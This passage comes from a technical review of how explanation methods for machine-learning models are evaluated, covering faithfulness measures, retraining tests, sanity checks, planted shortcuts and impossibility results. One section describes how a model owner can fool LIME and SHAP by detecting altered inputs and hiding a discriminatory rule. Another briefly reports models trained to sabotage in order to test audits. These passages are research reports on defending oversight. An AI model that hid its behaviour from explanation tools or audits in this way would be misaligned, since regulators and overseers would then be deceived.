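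Faithfulness correlation makes a weaker demand. It takes random sets S of n features and computes

correlation over S between s(x) − s(x with S removed) and the sum of φⱼ for j in S

An attribution does well if removing sets of features with larger total attributions lowers the model's score more. The totals don't have to equal the drops in score, as long as they rise and fall with them.

Deletion curves use only the order of the features. The user removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and records the score each time. Samek and colleagues summarise the curve as the average drop over L deletions:

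average drop = 1/(L + 1) × sum over k from 0 to L of [ s(x) − s(x with the top k removed) ]

Researchers call this the area over the perturbation curve. It tests whether the top-ranked features are the ones keeping the score high. For insertion curves, researchers instead start from a blank or blurred input, restore the features in order, and average the scores s(x with only the top k kept). The score recovers quickly if the ranking is good.

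The lender's applicant has two competing attributions. Removing one entry at a time gave (0, 0, 0.4), and Shapley values gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

| Measure | Better | One at a time (0, 0, 0.4) | Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single entries removed | Lower | 0 | 0.17 |
| Infidelity, pairs removed | Lower | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness correlation, single entries | Higher | 1 | −1 |
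| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | Higher | −1 | 1 |
| Average drop, one deletion | Higher | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average drop, three deletions | Higher | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Under all three measures, which attribution scores better depends on how many entries are removed. As before, the Shapley values correctly give the effect of removing both defaults but not of removing either one alone, and the opposite is true of the one-at-a-time attribution. The correlations are as extreme as they can be because three entries give only two different drops, but the reversal does not depend on that. Insertion slightly favours the Shapley order, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.80.

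### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form to show where they part. Each measure contains three choices:

1. The comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to run. Comprehensiveness uses one, with the whole rationale gone, while a deletion curve uses a series.
2. The assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness rewards only a fall in the score. A measure called the prediction gap on important features adds noise to the top-ranked features and rewards any change, up or down.
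3. The aggregation, meaning how to combine the results into one number. Most measures take an average, but faithfulness correlation takes a correlation.

Changing any of these can reverse a ranking. In one of their constructed cases, a model has four features, and three attributions explain the same output. The first has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second has the best sufficiency (13, against 19 and 14), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15). The model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the score.

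Researchers might disagree in this way because they hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share an idea but fill in its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason, since they hold that an explanation's purpose must determine what it claims. A list of numbers may predict how the score will change, rank the features, or pick out the top few. Measurement error can't account for the differences between the formulas, because they define different quantities even when every calculation is exact, as in the lender's table.

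Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker case against the first source. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs, and the common form allows no other kind of evidence. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject this shared standard, and none of the eight measures reflects their view. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures of attributions and rationales for prediction models, and the common form also excludes tests that retrain the model.

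### What a credit-refusal notice has to claim

If the missing details depend on the purpose of an explanation, then written rules for a particular setting should settle at least some of them. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US creditors have had to send to refused applicants, listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal, since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976.

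Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose those reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and computes each factor's Shapley value with an approved applicant as the reference. The notice then names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices in exactly the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation that gives particular weights to the sets of removed factors. The procedure therefore involves the same three choices as any other measure, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two parts of the first choice.

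One is the choice of reference. A notice explains why the creditor refused somebody instead of approving them, and Congress also meant it to teach applicants where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference close to the approval line. The official interpretation of the rules partly supports this. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The interpretation does not require any particular method, so a reference near the approval line is allowed but not mandatory. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several references, including the nearest point on the approval line, but illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

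The choice of reference changes the explanation for the lender's applicant. The approved profile closest to the approval threshold has no defaults and short employment (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1), with a score of 0.4. Against that reference, the Shapley values become (0.5, 0.5, 0), so short employment is no longer a reason for the refusal. This explains the refusal better, because the lender approves people with short employment if they have no defaults.

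The other is how to treat factors that act together. The duties of accuracy and completeness do not determine how to divide a joint effect, and a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shapley values avoid counting the same effect in full for several factors, but they can rank a factor lower even though correcting it alone would remove the whole effect, as with the short credit history and heavy credit use in the earlier example.

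Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues point to penalties that apply if either of two factors is adverse, which is how the lender treats defaults. If the reference is the nearest approved profile, correcting any single entry leaves the refused applicant's score at 1.4, so every factor gets 0 and the notice has no reasons to list. A creditor who uses Shapley values still has to argue that a notice should report shares of responsibility, since the rules do not establish that it should.

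### The case that the measures are unreliable

An older, harsher view is that the measures disagree because they are poor measures. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed the tools psychologists use to check questionnaires. They reasoned that a measure must be reliable to be valid, that is, to measure what it should, though reliability alone does not make it valid. They could test reliability even though nobody knew the true importance of each pixel.

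Their network classified the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 86% accuracy. They produced heat maps with four methods, plus an edge detector that does not use the network. They scored all the maps on 10,000 test images, using deletion curves and a correlation computed by removing one pixel at a time. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

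The first check was whether a measure ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, with 1 meaning the same order every time and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and the highest without the edge detector was 0.37.

The second check was whether different measures agreed about the same method's maps. The single-pixel correlation and the deletion curve had rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the method. Even two versions of the deletion curve that differed only in replacement colour had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77. Deleting the least relevant pixels first, where a good map should keep the score high for longer, reversed the ranking of methods, and the edge detector, which contains no information about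 the network, was among the best.

These numbers only partly support the charge of unreliability. Agreement between images would also be low if one method were more faithful for frogs and another for trucks. Part of the reversal also fits Shanklin and colleagues' account. Two of the methods give negative values to pixels that are evidence against the label, and deleting in ascending order removes those pixels first, so the test counts the strongest evidence against the label as irrelevant. The effect of the replacement colour is stronger evidence of unreliability, because no claim about the network depends on that colour. Tomsett and colleagues explain that painting an edge with the average colour leaves the edge visible, so the information has not been removed. They present their results as an illustration from one model and advise users to repeat the checks on their own models.

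The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that four removal tests rank heat-map methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that Poppi and colleagues built, which outscored leading methods on existing measures. Differences in purpose can explain why tests rank two sensible explanations in different orders, but they don't justify a high score for a map that is wrong for every purpose.

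A measure can also favour a method because both do the same thing. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and feature ablation (which removes one feature at a time). The study used 32 datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. For each class in each dataset, it included up to five cases that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong.

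One of their measures, the faithfulness estimate, changes features and correlates the attributions with the resulting changes in the prediction. They grouped the models by predictive performance. On the cases that every model got right, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 across the groups, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Pereira and colleagues attribute ablation's near-perfect scores to the logic it shares with the measure. The same effect appears in the lender's table, since an attribution made by removing single entries must have an infidelity of 0 when the test also removes single entries. On selectivity, a deletion-curve measure, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04 within any group. Ablation is therefore the clear choice by the faithfulness estimate, but selectivity gives little reason to prefer any of the three.

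Sarpong and Commey conclude from Tomsett and colleagues' work that no single measure should be treated as authoritative, and that researchers should report several and show where they disagree. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty measure, but it doesn't tell the lender which of two correctly calculated scores to act on. Averaging them would combine scores that test different claims.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

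All of these tests run the model on damaged inputs. A photograph with grey squares where the dog's face was does not resemble the photographs the network learned from. If the network's confidence drops sharply, the face may have mattered, or the network may be responding erratically to grey squares because it has never seen them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three decisions that affect the result: the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the true one.

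Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, the accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

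Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore adds a training step:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map, because the removed pixels held information that the new network could not recover.

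Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 features carried any information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve useless features.

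The full experiment covered 18 ways of producing importance scores, three image datasets and five trained networks for each setting. Plain gradients and two common refinements did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an importance map, did much better than random.

### What retraining measures instead

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original network. When accuracy does not drop, the result is ambiguous. Suppose the lender's two bureaus have agreed about every applicant so far. Removing a and retraining would produce an equally accurate model that uses b, even though the lender's current formula uses both. Hooker and colleagues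 expect accuracy to fall suddenly when they remove the last copy of such redundant information, so they test several levels of removal. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison partly because it scores a method across a dataset and cannot score the explanation of a single image.

A less obvious fault is that the shapes and positions of the removed regions carry information about the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can classify the image by where pixels are missing, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. When they trained a network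 on only the shapes of the removed regions in CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They ranked eight methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 when a constant colour filled the gaps and 0.61 with ROAD. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD skips retraining and needs less than 1% of the computing time.

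Changing the filling removed much of the disagreement between the two removal orders without altering the claim that either one tests, so a good part of the disagreement in this experiment was an artefact. On Shanklin and colleagues' account of why measures disagree, the two orders could still reasonably produce different rankings, because they test different claims. Rong and colleagues do not expect the remaining disagreement to disappear, since a method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

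ROAD scores, like ROAR scores, can improve without the heat map becoming more faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a heat map without looking at the model cannot add information about the model, so if blurring a map improves its score, the improvement cannot come from greater faithfulness. They tested two ways of blurring maps, making 81 comparisons for each across three datasets. The two methods improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78.

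The cause seems to be the shape of the removed region. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large block. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as randomly scattered pixels, but 28% when half was removed as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither removal used any information about the model. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy.

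Song and colleagues also construct a case where an uninformative explanation gets the best possible ROAR score. The label is the result of the first of two coin tosses, and the second is irrelevant. An informative map marks whichever coin a given model relies on. A map that marks the first coin for every model contains no information about the model, but it gets the top score because removing that coin destroys all information about the label. ROAR therefore measures whether a map finds what is useful in the data, even if the model doesn't use it. The same confusion between the world and the model can make an explanation convincing.

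The finding also means that some of the advantage of Hooker and colleagues' two winning methods may come from removing compact regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to ROAR and ROAD scores, rather than abandoning either test.

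### Keeping the same number of words

Tests on language models have a related problem. Deleting words outright leaves broken sentences, so Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test in 2024. It treats each word's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. The test blanks out the numerical representation of the words that it doesn't keep, and measures how far the model's probabilities for its next word move. The "soft" version of sufficiency is

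soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the original probabilities and those after the change, and D₀ is the distance when every word is blank. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the keeping probabilities, so that important words tend to go, and divides the resulting distance by D₀.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that a method that gives words generally higher scores keeps more of them. On film reviews, with the model Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average and three gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random attributions got a higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 against about 0.087 for the other three, because they left the model more of the review.

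The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) × sum of sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Take four words with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.305. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The ranking of the words stays the same, and any other method adjusted to π = 0.45 will keep the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

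Huang and Chan compared eight methods with random attributions on five datasets, using Llama and another language model, Mistral-7B. After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because random attributions still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Their new method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method consistently led on sufficiency.

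The correction equalises the amount of text but leaves the inputs unnatural, since ordinary sentences do not contain blanked-out words. The methods also outperformed random attributions only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all, or whether the methods rank the most important words incorrectly.

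## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

When nobody knows which features a model relied on, a poor test result is hard to interpret. Researchers can make it easier to interpret by building a case in which they know part of the correct explanation beforehand. For example, they can train a network to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, then check whether a heat map marks the tag. Usually they know only one fact about the correct explanation, such as that it should include the tag, and the test covers only that fact.

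### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Suppose a lender's program explained each decision by listing every adverse entry in the applicant's file. The list might look sensible, but it would be the same whatever formula the lender used.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests to look for this fault in heat-map methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back towards the input, and drew a new map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained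 on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when every weight was random. They did change when the labels were shuffled, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

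The result for integrated gradients was less clear. This method averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference in pixel values between the two images. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after several stages of randomisation, partly because the multiplication copies the image's structure into the map. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, changed almost immediately. The rank correlation between old and new maps fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they ignored them.

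### Criticisms and revised tests

A map can also stay the same because the correct explanation has not changed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a map of a random network might reasonably highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the trained network had to use something more specific. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Plain gradients also passed. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also reran the tests and found that methods that don't modify the gradient calculation are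 sensitive to random weights.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems. The first is that noise scores well, because methods score higher when their maps before and after randomisation are less similar, and two maps of unrelated random noise have almost no similarity. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

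The second problem with the randomisation test is that randomising the layers near the output leaves much of the network intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass whatever the later weights are, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues tested methods by covering parts of images instead, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation.

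Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network and computes

score = (H₁ − H₀) / H₀

where H₀ and H₁ are the entropy of the map's values before and after. Entropy measures how evenly the values are spread over their range. A higher score is better, because the map of a random network should be less orderly.

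The revisions changed the rankings. Under the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but still outscored some real methods in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Across their experiments, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

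Every method tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all of them pass if the test is used only to check whether an explanation depends on the network, which is its best use. The test can expose an edge detector presented as an explanation, but it is a poor way to rank methods that do use the network.

### Planting a shortcut

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in datasets of hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each dataset, then trained networks on the altered images.

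The researchers checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding it to images from other classes. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this changed its prediction to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

Heat maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked for it. When the network used the tag in hand X-rays, four methods produced maps that scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the same methods also marked the tag when the network ignored it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

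In practice, a developer may not know there is a shortcut to look for. To study this, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
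|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the shortcut model 3 instead of 4. The explanations lowered their confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rated it below the midpoint. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on concepts defined in advance, so someone must already suspect the shortcut. The influential training images did not help people tell the two models apart, since the median rating was 3 in every condition.

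*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring any type of explanation by how much the explanations of models with and without a shortcut differ. Adebayo and colleagues' results are compatible with this view. On ordinary hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods gave maps for the two networks with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak, so the maps did contain some trace of the shortcut. But a developer with one suspect network has no normal copy to compare it with, and a difference between two maps does not show that a hospital tag is the cause.

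### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can also change a feature inside a network and compare the effect with the feature's attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in the model's layer 7 as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

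They trained two classifiers on these features to separate positive from negative film reviews, one a weighted sum and the other a small neural network. They explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP (the usual software for Shapley values), integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. They then increased each of 116 features in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

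The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and measured effects. The column for size ignores signs, and the column for direction keeps them.

| Classifier | Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | SHAP (identical here to the two gradient methods) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weighted sum | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
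| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient times distance from average | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The asterisks mark correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP gave a weak indication of which features had large effects and almost none of whether an effect was positive or negative. Reading the weights of the first classifier worked better for determining direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction. The three attribution methods still agreed with one another on the small network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

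The correlations may also be low because SHAP was explaining the classifiers, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A classifier may use features that predict a review's sentiment but do not affect GPT-2's next-word predictions. SHAP could then describe the classifier perfectly and still fail this test. The study is therefore better evidence against using such a classifier to learn about GPT-2 than against SHAP's faithfulness to the classifier. It also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

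A second experiment came closer to having a known answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only emotional word from some sentences and added a short emotional clause to neutral ones. They tested whether the attributions distinguished the features whose activity had changed from randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's output had shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may cause small changes in many features.

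### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Experiments leave open whether a better-trained network or a more careful user would get better results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to a whole class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Methods in this class have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data.
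- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature. For example, the user may want to know whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each taken for the worst case among all the models the user might face. Then

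specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than a coin toss.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference data include values outside the small range that interests the user. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

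A model with one feature shows why the result holds. If the feature's current value is 1 and its reference value is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). The model could be f(x) = x, or it could equal 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models give 0 at the reference and 1 at the current value, so both get an attribution of 1. But raising x slightly from its current value increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

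The theorem doesn't imply that the attributions are miscalculated. A defender can reply that Shapley values report shares of the difference from a reference, as the lender's (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) correctly does, and were never meant to predict the effects of small changes. But people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, which doesn't follow from the values alone.

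The theorem also has limits. It describes the worst case, and real training might produce only well-behaved models. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the plain gradient is reliable because it measures their effect. A user can also test the model directly on altered inputs, though this can take many runs. In one of the paper's examples, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

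Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case is typical by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase a network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

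*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. If the lender's two bureaus always agree, a faithful ranking would have to differ between a model that uses only the first bureau and one that uses only the second, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both.

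### Models built to look harmless

In the one-feature example, two models with opposite behaviour happened to share an explanation. A model's owner can also arrange this on purpose, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of an input, many of which do not look like real data. A dishonest owner can therefore add a detector that separates real inputs from altered ones. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to altered copies, and the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

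Suppose a lender's files contain 19 entries about defaults, which always agree in genuine files, plus one entry for short employment and one for living in a particular neighbourhood. If the 19 entries agree, the model refuses anyone from that neighbourhood and nobody else. If they disagree, which happens only in altered copies, it refuses anyone with short employment and nobody else. Take a refused applicant whose entries are all 1, with a file of zeros as the reference. Shapley values average each entry's effect on the decision as the entries change from 0 to 1 in random order. The neighbourhood entry changes the decision only if it comes before or after all 19 default entries, which happens one time in ten. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.1, while that of short employment is 0.9, although short employment has never affected a real decision.

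The calculation in this example is correct, so a regulator who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The regulator needs to run the model the lender uses on inputs the lender did not choose. Changing only the neighbourhood in a genuine file would reveal the rule, because the 19 default entries would still agree. If a better detector recognised that change too, the regulator could compare real applicants who differ in little except where they live, or inspect the code. Without such access, an explanation from a company with an interest in the outcome is closer to the company's own statement about its model than to independent evidence.

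### Descriptions of internal activity in words

Some newer tools describe a language model's internal activity in words instead of numbers. The simplest label the features of a sparse autoencoder. As Xie and Al-Moubayed explain, a person or another model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label that fits them. The label describes where the feature is active, but not what the model does with it. A feature labelled "praise" might be active in favourable film reviews and still have no effect on the next word the model predicts.

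One way to check a feature's label is to use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. A stronger check is to change the feature's activation and see whether the model's output shifts as the label implies. If suppressing a feature labelled "praise" does not change how the model continues a review, the label may correctly describe the passages that activate the feature, but it does not explain the model's behaviour.

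In December 2025 Anthropic published Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer open questions about their own internal activity. Researchers can test such a tool by planting a trait in a model and asking the tool about it. They should also ask about a model without the trait, because a tool that reports the trait in both models isn't detecting it. In January 2026 Anthropic tested its pre-release audits as a whole by training models to sabotage the company openly, and reported that the audits can catch such a model. That result does not show how well the audits would work on a model that hides its aims, or how much any single tool contributed.

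### From a constructed case to a real one

Finding a planted shortcut is evidence that a method will find real ones only to the extent that they resemble the planted one. A hospital tag is small, visible and in a fixed place, and the networks in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments relied on it heavily. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the image. A scanner may affect the whole image slightly, which would make its effect more like the blurred background that the methods struggled to find. Even a small change in the test can affect the result, as with SHAP's different scores for added and deleted words.

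Failure on such a test is easier to generalise than success, provided the supposed right answer is correct. A method that misses a large tag on which the network depends will probably miss subtler shortcuts. But a failure can also depend on the choice of images, as guided backpropagation's failure with random weights partly did.

A hospital that wanted to use heat maps to check its own X-ray model could first test the maps on similar networks with known shortcuts. It could train the same type of network on its own images with shortcuts of several kinds and strengths, include a network without any, and have radiologists examine the maps without knowing which network was which. If the real model's maps then highlighted a tag, the hospital could erase the tag from real X-rays and see whether the diagnoses changed. This last check doesn't depend on how closely the test networks resemble the real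 model, but it can only test a shortcut that somebody has already noticed.

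## Stability, consistency and stated uncertainty

Researchers can test stability by changing an input slightly, or by rerunning the method, and measuring how much the explanation changes. The test takes few resources, works on any model, and doesn't require planting a shortcut or knowing the right explanation. However, it doesn't show whether the explanation should have changed.

### Measuring stability

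Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. Their measure is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the explanation of input x, written as a list of numbers, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. A low value means the explanation changes little relative to the change in the input. When features can't change by small amounts, as with yes-or-no entries, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with similar cases in the test data.

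Suppose the lender's bureaus report how serious a default is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is still max(a, b) + 0.4c. One applicant has a = 0.52 and b = 0.50, and a second has a = 0.50 and b = 0.52. They have the same employment record, so the table leaves c out. Their files are 0.028 apart, and their scores are equal.

| Explanation | First applicant | Second applicant | Distance between explanations | Ratio |
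|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 | 50 |
| Shapley values, clean file as reference | (0.27, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.27) | 0.028 | 1 |

Only the more serious default affects the score, so the gradient switches completely from one bureau to the other. Across all nearby applicants, the largest ratio is 100 for the gradient and about 1.1 for Shapley values. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the measure only to compare methods. Shapley values score better on it here, although both rows of the table are correct.

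In one set of experiments, adding slight noise to a handwritten digit hardly changed the network's confidence but greatly changed some explanations, especially those from LIME and occlusion. The experiments also included an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looked the same as the original. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

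### Where instability comes from

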